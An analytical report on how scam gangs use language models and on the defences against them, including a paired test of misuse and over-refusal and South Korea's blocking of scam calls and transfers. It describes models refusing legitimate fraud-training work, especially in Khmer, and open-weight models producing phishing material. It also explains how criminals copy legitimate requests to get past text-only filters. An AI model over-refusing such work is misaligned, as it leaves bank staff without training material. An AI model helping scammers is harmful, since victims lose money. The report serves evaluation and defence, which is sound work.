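An account's history can show signs of fraud that a single message doesn't. A user who translates the same affectionate text for 60 strangers and then asks for help with a payment complaint is probably running a romance scam. Such patterns are as clear in Khmer as in English, though a reviewer still needs a good translation before banning anyone. Developers also have to be careful with location, because a rule that treats heavy use from Cambodia as suspicious would punish honest businesses there.

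By this standard, Chatterbox looked like a scam gang. It ran dozens of fake personas with artificial selfies, moved conversations with strangers to shared WhatsApp accounts, and used residential proxies, which make traffic seem to come from ordinary homes. No rule based on behaviour alone could reliably distinguish it from a romance scam, so the people running such a project need to tell the developer who they are in advance.

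Signals are details that connect a gang's activity on one service to its activity on another, such as phone numbers, web addresses and bank accounts. Developers can receive signals as well as share them, as WhatsApp's lead in the Poipet case shows. Decoys are a good source of signals, but sharing has to be fast, because a gang may empty a mule account within minutes, long before a list reaches every bank. A mule may be a student who sold access to an account or someone whose identity a gang stole, so to avoid mistakes, a bank should check a listed account and allow an appeal rather than close it automatically.

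Verification would favour the Korean police or a large bank, whose identity a developer can easily confirm, over a volunteer group in Laos that may be the only one writing scam warnings in Lao. Police credentials can't always be trusted either, because local officials protect some scam centres. Developers could reduce both problems by approving a task instead of an institution. For example, they might let a bank trainer produce annotated sample calls for six months, with records of use and no automatic sending. A local university or a regional consumer body could vouch for smaller groups.

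### A paired test of misuse and over-refusal

A developer that measures only how often its model refuses criminals can improve its score by refusing everyone. A paired test prevents this. Native speakers in each locale write matching legitimate and criminal requests about the same scam, with the same institutions and level of detail. In one pair, a trainer at a Seoul bank might ask for a short dialogue with a fake court clerk, with the warning signs marked. A criminal would ask for the same call, tailored to a particular person and without the warning signs.

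Native speakers then count how often the model gives the criminal useful help, and how often it refuses the trainer or gives an answer too vague to use. The writers should also include ordinary requests that merely sound alarming, such as help with a real police summons or a bank's fraud warning.

The figures below are invented for illustration and assume 200 pairs in each locale. The last two columns apply the error rates to 1,000 criminal and 3,000 legitimate requests, a ratio based on OpenAI's estimate that people use ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times as often as they use it for fraud.

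| Locale | Misuse missed | Legitimate work refused | Criminal requests blocked, of 1,000 | Legitimate requests refused, of 3,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, English | 20 of 200 (10%) | 16 of 200 (8%) | 900 | 240 |
| South Korea, Korean | 50 of 200 (25%) | 20 of 200 (10%) | 750 | 300 |
| Cambodia, Khmer | 30 of 200 (15%) | 90 of 200 (45%) | 850 | 1,350 |

The model is much worse at telling criminals from honest users in Khmer than in Korean, and in Khmer it blocks more legitimate requests than criminal ones. A test of misuse alone would miss this and rank Khmer above Korean. To fix these errors, the model needs more examples of the scams it fails to recognise in Korean and examples of legitimate work in Khmer. With 200 pairs, each rate has a margin of error of up to seven percentage points, so the test can detect gaps as large as these but not small ones.

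Developers should publish both how often their models fulfil scammers' requests and how often they refuse legitimate fraud-prevention work, because no single score can determine how much weight each error deserves. One missed scam request might help a gang take US$52,000, the average loss in a Korean official-impersonation case. Most mistaken refusals delay someone by a few minutes, but some could leave Cambodian bank clerks without training material in their own language.

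A criminal can also copy the trainer's request word for word. A filter that uses only the text can't distinguish the two requests, so if it refuses 30% of such requests, it refuses 30% of the trainers and misses 70% of the criminals. For any text-only filter, these two error rates add up to 100%. Only information from outside the text, such as the account's history or a verified identity, can lower both at once. The test should therefore include some pairs of identical requests with different account histories attached.

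Outside researchers may need permission to run such a test. OpenAI allows model evaluation and benchmarking but forbids "unsolicited safety testing", and a set of 200 criminal requests could count as either.

### When criminals switch to open-weight models

The obvious objection to all these controls is that a gang can switch to a model that anyone can download. Chatterbox shows that two such models, DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, can keep professional scammers chatting for weeks, so they can do the same with a lonely pensioner.

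Mishra and colleagues ran eight of these models on their own computer and sent each 200 requests for voice-phishing material. Llama 3.1 8B produced something usable in 19.5% of cases and Vicuna 13B in 98.5%. Several models that had correctly labelled prompts as phishing in the sorting task still produced phishing material when asked, so training a model to recognise fraud doesn't make it refuse to produce it.

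Broad refusals are harder to justify when criminals can easily switch to another model. In the illustrative Khmer example, if four in five of the criminals whose requests the developer blocked carried on with another model, blocking 850 requests would prevent only 170 from being answered, while honest users would still get 1,350 refusals. Some honest users would switch too, as the Chatterbox team did, but a bank clerk usually can't install a different model at work.

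The largest open-weight models need expensive servers, so many users rent access to them instead of running them themselves. Chatterbox used both of its Chinese models through Fireworks AI, an American hosting company. Such a host can see prompts, payments and patterns of use, and can ban an account just as OpenAI can. Hosts in other countries may not monitor or ban users, and a gang can still run a smaller model on its own machine.

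Developers could also supply a filter with the model. Mishra and colleagues trained small programs to read each prompt before it reaches the model, and the best one classified 98.27% of test prompts correctly. The labels used to judge this came mostly from a majority vote of five models, though human experts decided the cases without a clear majority. One AI model wrote the web, email and text-message phishing prompts and another wrote the legitimate prompts, so the filter may have relied partly on differences in their writing styles. The best filter builds on DistilBERT, a model trained on English text, so a Korean or Thai version would need new training data.

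Whoever controls the computer can delete such a filter, so it wouldn't stop a determined gang. It would still be useful to a hosting company, or to a firm that wants to stop its staff from misusing a model. The researchers share their prompts only after verification, which at least avoids giving criminals a large collection of tested requests.

Gangs that switch still have to choose a model, pay for hardware or a host, and check whether the Thai is any good. But a seller of scam software such as CloudSeven can do this work once for all its customers, so banning individual workers' accounts would achieve little against it. OpenAI itself concluded from the Poipet case that disrupting scams effectively requires reaching the organisations that run and profit from them.

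## South Korea's blocking of scam calls and transfers

A gang that switches to another language model still needs phone numbers that people answer and bank accounts that can receive the money. South Korea has tried to block both since October 2025. Voice-phishing losses have fallen by more than half since then, but police also stepped up action against gangs in Cambodia that autumn, so it is hard to tell how much of the fall the blocking caused.

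### A record year and a sharp fall

Voice phishing losses reached a record 1.2578 trillion won (about US$880 million) in 2025, according to police figures for the five years to 2025 in 김 (2026), *권영진 의원, 보이스피싱 한 번 당하면 5384만원…피해액 1조2578억*.

| Year | Cases | Losses (billion won) | Average per case (million won) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 30,982 | 774.4 | 25 |
| 2022 | 21,832 | 543.8 | 25 |
| 2023 | 18,902 | 447.2 | 24 |
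| 2024 | 20,839 | 854.5 | 41 |
| 2025 | 23,360 | 1,257.8 | 54 |

The average victim lost 8.62 million won in 2016, about a sixth of the 2025 average of about 54 million, according to 최 (2026), in *보이스피싱 피해 1.2조 역대 최대…"송금 전 차단 체계로 바꿔야*. Gangs moved from offering fake loans to posing as officials, which takes more money per case, so the increase doesn't necessarily mean that callers became more persuasive. Scams by callers posing as officials grew from 23% of cases in 2021 to 57% in 2025, when they took about 74 million won per case, against about 27 million for other scams. At those amounts, the 2021 mix of scams would give an average of about 38 million won, so the changed mix explains a little over half of the rise since 2021.

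Cases and losses then fell. Police recorded 7,940 cases from January to July 2026, down from 14,707 in the same months of 2025, and losses fell from 776.6 billion won to 361.4 billion, according to 이데일리's *AI로 의심 번호 거르고 변작기 단속했더니…피싱 피해 `절반`* (2026). Two other reports help show when the fall began. *보이스피싱 피해 10개월째 감소…피해액 43%↓* (박, 2026) describes a government review of October 2025 to July 2026. *정부 '초국가범죄' 대응 1년···보이스피싱 피해액 57.5%↓* (이, 2026) covers January to September 2026, when cases were 50.2% lower and losses 57.5% lower than a year earlier. Subtracting one period from another gives these monthly averages.

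| Period | Cases per month | Losses per month (billion won) | Average per case (million won) |
|---|---|---|---|
| January–July 2025 | 2,101 | 111 | 53 |
| August–September 2025 | 2,020 | 105 | 52 |
| October–December 2025 | 1,538 | 90 | 59 |
| January–July 2026 | 1,134 | 52 | 46 |
| August–September 2026 | about 700 | about 29 | about 42 |

The fall in losses began in October 2025 and was still getting steeper a year later, but it started from a very high level. If losses continue at the pace of August and September, the total for 2026 will be roughly 500 billion won, between the totals for 2022 and 2023. Losses have also fallen before, by 42% from 2021 to 2023, and then nearly tripled over the next two years.

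### Blocking numbers and sharing data

The fastest of the new defences blocks the scammer's phone number. Since November 2025, police have worked with the Korea Internet & Security Agency (KISA), Samsung and the three mobile networks to stop a suspect number from making or receiving calls for seven days. The block takes effect within ten minutes, compared with the two or three days it used to take to suspend a number. By early September 2026 they had blocked 115,088 numbers. The seven-day limit reduces the harm from mistakes, but a restaurant that can't take bookings for a week still loses money. The government review gives no figure for wrongly blocked numbers.

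Longer suspensions can still be slow to take effect, because the victim first has to file a form and attach evidence such as a screenshot of the call log. *보이스피싱 신고하고 기다렸는데…그새 추가 피해 1억 3,690만 원* (강, 2026) describes a number in Daejeon that stayed in service for seven days after it was reported, while the gang used it to take 44 million won in three more cases. Police data showed five such numbers in 2026, with 12 further cases and losses of 136.9 million won in total. Those losses are a tiny share of the year's total, but they leave out slow suspensions with only one further case.

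Scam gangs use devices called repeaters to make overseas calls look domestic. Blocking one number achieves little if a gang has hundreds more on the SIM cards in its repeaters, but when police seize a repeater, the gang loses every number in it at once. The authorities also act against phone companies that let disguised calls through. In July 2026 they cancelled the registration of an internet-phone company that had ignored an order to prevent false caller numbers, 아시아뉴스통신 reported.

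The reporting centre that opened in October 2025 takes calls around the clock. Previously, people could report scams only during the day on weekdays. The centre also answers 98% of calls, up from about 60%. The higher answer rate may matter more than the longer hours, because gangs that impersonate officials often work during office hours.

Banks, phone companies and police each see a different part of a scam. 이데일리's *보이스피싱 정보 한곳에 모았더니…664억원 피해 막았다* (2026) describes a fake prosecutor who told someone close to retirement to install a remote-control app and open a new mobile line. A phone company can see the new line and a bank can see an unusual transfer, but neither is very suspicious by itself. Banks, phone companies and police now share such information on a common platform. Between October 2025 and July 2026, they exchanged 463,000 pieces of information and used them to freeze accounts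 and block numbers.

The government says the platform prevented losses of 66.4 billion won. Total losses over the same ten months were 481.3 billion won lower than a year earlier, so even if the estimate is right, the platform accounts for only about 14% of the decrease.

### Call analysis on the phone

LG Uplus, one of South Korea's three mobile networks, analyses calls in progress through its calling app, ixi-O. *Real-time on-device vishing detection and anti-deepvoice protection*, a case study from the mobile industry's trade body, GSMA, describes how the app works. It turns speech into text, and a small language model on the phone checks whether the conversation looks like voice phishing. Another program checks whether the voice is synthetic. If either detects something suspicious, the phone sounds an alert and shows a warning. The audio never leaves the phone, which makes the monitoring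 easier to accept.

LG Uplus trained the language model on real cases from the police, as the ScriptMind team did. In a second document with the same title, GSMA reports 95% accuracy and about 5,500 detections a month, but no false-positive rate. The 95% can hardly be the app's accuracy on everyday calls. If the app wrongly flagged 5% of legitimate calls, 110,000 such calls would produce 5,500 false alarms, and even a modest number of users make more calls than that in a month. The figure probably comes from a test in which a large share of the calls were scams.

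After its synthetic-voice detector caught 5,500 calls within a month, LG Uplus estimated that it had prevented 290 billion won in losses. That estimate is much too high, since the whole country was losing about 111 billion won a month. It comes to 53 million won per call, almost exactly the average loss in a voice-phishing case, so the company apparently assumed that every call would have led to a theft. Some of the 5,500 calls may not have come from Korean gangs using synthetic voices, because honest businesses use such voices too and the detector may make mistakes.

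LG Uplus can also find victims without analysing what anyone says, by tracking the servers that gangs use to control their malicious apps. When a customer's phone contacts one of these servers, the company blocks the connection and tells the police. It warns the customer through the messaging service KakaoTalk, because the malicious app could delete an ordinary text message. Customers can get help at the company's 1,800 shops, and staff also visit possible victims with police to check their phones. LG Uplus sent these warnings to about 3,000 people in the first four weeks.

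### False positives at the five largest banks

Banks' fraud-detection systems compare each transaction with the customer's normal behaviour and other data. If a payment looks risky enough, the bank temporarily suspends it. The Korea Times' *Voice phishing cases detected by major banks double in 2025* (2026) gives the results for the five largest banks.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Transactions flagged as possible voice phishing | 796,000 | 1.11 million |
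| Transactions on which banks took temporary action | 125,000 | 157,000 |
| Transactions confirmed as fraud | 4,343 | 8,760 |
| Confirmed, as a share of flags | 0.5% | 0.8% |
| Confirmed, as a share of actions | 3.5% | 5.6% |

In 2025, the banks flagged about 127 transactions and interrupted about 18 for each fraud they confirmed. About 148,000 of the interrupted transactions, or about 400 a day, were not confirmed as fraud.

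Not all of these 148,000 cases were false positives. A victim who thinks he is helping a prosecutor may tell the bank that he is buying a car, so the bank releases the money. Other customers may have dropped a payment after the bank's call without anyone finding out who had asked for it.

The ratios also don't show how many frauds the banks missed. Dividing the 8,760 confirmed transactions by the year's 23,360 police cases doesn't give the share of frauds the banks caught, because one victim may make several transfers, other banks handle some of the payments, and a fraud may never become a police case if the bank stops the money in time.

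Calculating how often banks interrupt legitimate payments also requires the total number of payments. If the five banks had handled a hypothetical one billion legitimate payments, they would have interrupted at most one in 6,700.

The share of actions that turn out to be fraud depends on both how common fraud is and how good the system is. If fraud halved and the system worked as before, the banks would confirm about 4,380 frauds among 152,600 actions, or 2.9%. A lower share in 2026 would therefore not prove that detection had got worse. The improvement from 2024 to 2025 is more encouraging, because confirmed frauds doubled while voice-phishing cases rose by only 12%.

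Interrupting 17 other customers for each confirmed fraud is justified if the interruptions do less harm than the fraud would have done. If stopping a fraudulent transfer saves 10 million won, for example, those customers could lose an average of about 590,000 won (US$410) each before the harm outweighed the benefit. A phone call and an hour's delay cost far less than that, although a buyer who misses the deadline for a flat could lose much more.

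Stopping a payment before it goes through matters because banks often freeze the receiving account too late. Banks froze 102,307 accounts used for fraud in 2025, up from 57,990 in 2021, but the share of stolen money that victims got back fell from 35.9% to 26.3%. According to 최, gangs often move the money to another account or into cryptocurrency before the freeze. Cho Sung-mok, who heads a research institute on consumer finance, wants banks to warn customers before they confirm a transfer. His institute cites a private fraud database, TheCheat, which flagged 12.19 million suspicious transactions in 2025 just before the money left, more than 500 for every voice-phishing case. Many probably involved other frauds, such as sellers who never send the goods, but people who see frequent warnings may stop reading them.

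### What caused the fall

Several organisations have claimed credit for the same fall in voice phishing. 이데일리's *올 들어 보이스피싱 49% 줄어…24시간 상담·번호 선제차단 효과* (2026) credits the round-the-clock centre and the early blocking of numbers. 이 credits the financial authorities, which created new powers to suspend suspicious accounts and confiscate criminal proceeds. But the new account suspensions began on 30 June 2026, when cases had already been falling for almost nine months, and they apply to frauds that the law doesn't count as voice phishing.

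In a local education scheme, Toss Bank and the police sent retired officers to teach 3,426 people about fraud. 지 (2026), in *보이스피싱 52.9% 증발”...토스뱅크·경찰청 합작 ‘동네 베테랑’의 위력*, reports that cases in the areas they served fell by 52.9% between June and September compared with a year earlier. But the monthly averages above imply a nationwide fall of about 65% in August and September, so these areas may have done no better than the rest of the country. The lessons could still have helped the people who attended.

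The raids in Cambodia are a much stronger rival explanation. They intensified after the death of a Korean student there caused public anger in 2025. A joint Korean–Cambodian police unit arrested 289 people in its first year, and reports of Koreans abducted or held in Cambodia in connection with scams fell by about 93%, according to *캄보디아발 보이스피싱, 1년 만에 절반으로 '뚝'* (박, 2026). A few hundred arrests can have a large effect because some gangs steal so much. 강 reports that one gang in Phnom Penh took 53.2 billion won in 382 cases in 2025 and 2026. About a dozen gangs of that size could account for half of the losses in the record year.

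Arrests may also just push gangs into other countries. Scam arrests in Vietnam tripled as Cambodia became quieter, according to 박 and 김 (2026), in *[단독] "불법인 것 알지?" 캄보디아 잠잠해지니 베트남서 스캠 검거 3배 급증*. Their newspaper contacted a supposed telemarketing company abroad in August to find out how gangs recruit, and the company got back in touch in October. South Korea's foreign ministry has seen gangs move as far as the Middle East and Africa, 이데일리 reported. But cases in South Korea were still falling in the summer of 2026, which suggests that gangs lost time and staff by moving or that the blocking made it harder to resume work from a new country.

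Gangs don't appear to have made up for the fall in voice phishing by switching to the four related frauds that police count with it: messenger phishing, text-message phishing, sexual blackmail over video and romance scams. The five types together cost victims 1.4668 trillion won in 2025 and 413.1 billion in the first half of 2026. If voice phishing accounted for about 310 billion won of the second figure, as its average for January to July implies, the other four cost victims about 17 billion won a month in both periods.

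That comparison leaves out fake investment groups, fake side jobs and "no-show" scams, in which someone who claims to work for a prison or city hall tricks a shopkeeper into paying a fake wholesaler. Losses from these newer frauds and romance scams had only started to fall by June 2026, when police reported a drop of 32.5% in one month (장, 2026, *노쇼사기 등 '신종 스캠' 피해 감소세…피해액 한달새 32.5% 줄어*). Some gangs may therefore have switched to these frauds in the preceding months. The older law excludes frauds disguised as the sale of goods or services, a gap that the new powers to suspend accounts were meant to close. In about five weeks, banks froze 3,750 accounts, 1,376 of them over no-show scams (도, 2026, *"시청 무전기 대신 사주세요" 믿었다간⋯공무원 사칭 '노쇼사기' 기승*). Police also want a general law against frauds with many victims (조, 2026, *7월까지 보이스피싱 46%↓…경찰 "다중피해사기 방지법 제정*).

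A change in reporting is the least likely explanation for the fall in recorded cases. The centre now answers nearly every call, day and night, whereas it used to miss four in ten, so it should record a larger share of cases than before. If it does, the true fall was larger than the recorded one.

The fall in voice phishing is therefore probably real, and both the raids and the blocking are likely to have contributed. How much each contributed is unknown because the raids, the reporting centre and the number blocking all began within a few weeks of each other. Koreans abroad could provide a comparison. Fewer gangs in Cambodia means fewer calls to both Seoul and Toronto, but blocking Korean numbers and monitoring Korean bank accounts does little to protect someone with a Canadian phone and bank. If losses fell as sharply among Koreans in Canada as in South Korea, the raids would be the better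 explanation.

The joint phishing unit of prosecutors and police closed in October 2026. It had booked 1,381 suspects in about four years, according to 이데일리's *보이스피싱 검경 합수단 해체…4년간 1381명 입건* (2026). The unit can't explain the fall in losses by itself, since it was also operating while losses climbed to their record. A rise in losses after its closure would suggest that it had been holding them down, but even that would be hard to interpret because the closure coincided with a wider reform of the prosecution service.

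### How the defences would cope with better-written scams

Most of these defences work without analysing what the scammer says. Seizing a repeater or blocking a malicious app's server hurts a gang equally whether its script is good or bad. A bank's system can flag a pensioner's transfer of his savings to an account he has never paid before, whatever the caller told him.

The scammer's script affects how well number blocking works, because someone usually has to recognise the scam and report the number. Suppose one in 20 people called reports the number and 1% pay. A gang can then make about 20 calls before the first report and gets an average of 0.2 victims per number. If a better script halves the share who report and doubles the share who pay, the gang makes about 40 calls and gets 0.8 victims, four times as many. These calls all come before the report, so shortening the ten minutes it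 takes to block a number would not help much. Police could compensate by looking for unusual calling patterns, such as hundreds of calls a day from one number to strangers.

The phone app is more vulnerable because its language model assesses the conversation itself. The model was trained on past cases and may miss a new pretext, especially one that avoids talk of warrants and bank accounts until the victim has moved to another app.

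Language models can also help a gang get past a bank's checks. A clerk who questions a large payment relies on the customer's answers, and a caller with a good model could take a minute to prepare the victim for those questions, with a believable reason for each payment. Banks that rely on such explanations would then release more fraudulent transfers. Automatic delays on large payments to new recipients would weaken less, because they don't depend on the customer's answers.

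Gangs can also avoid the channels these controls cover. Calls and text messages were the first contact in 94% of voice-phishing cases from January to August 2026, so controls on phone numbers reach many of them. But the head of KISA warns in 전자신문's *[ET시론] 우회하는 보이스피싱, 대응 고삐를 늦출 수 없다* (2026) that gangs turn to texts when the authorities block their calls, and to social media when the authorities block their texts. A scammer who meets his victim through a social media advert and collects cash in person needs neither a Korean phone number nor a bank account. Language models are already good at the written conversation this requires, so blocking phone calls may push gangs towards the kind of fraud that models help with most.
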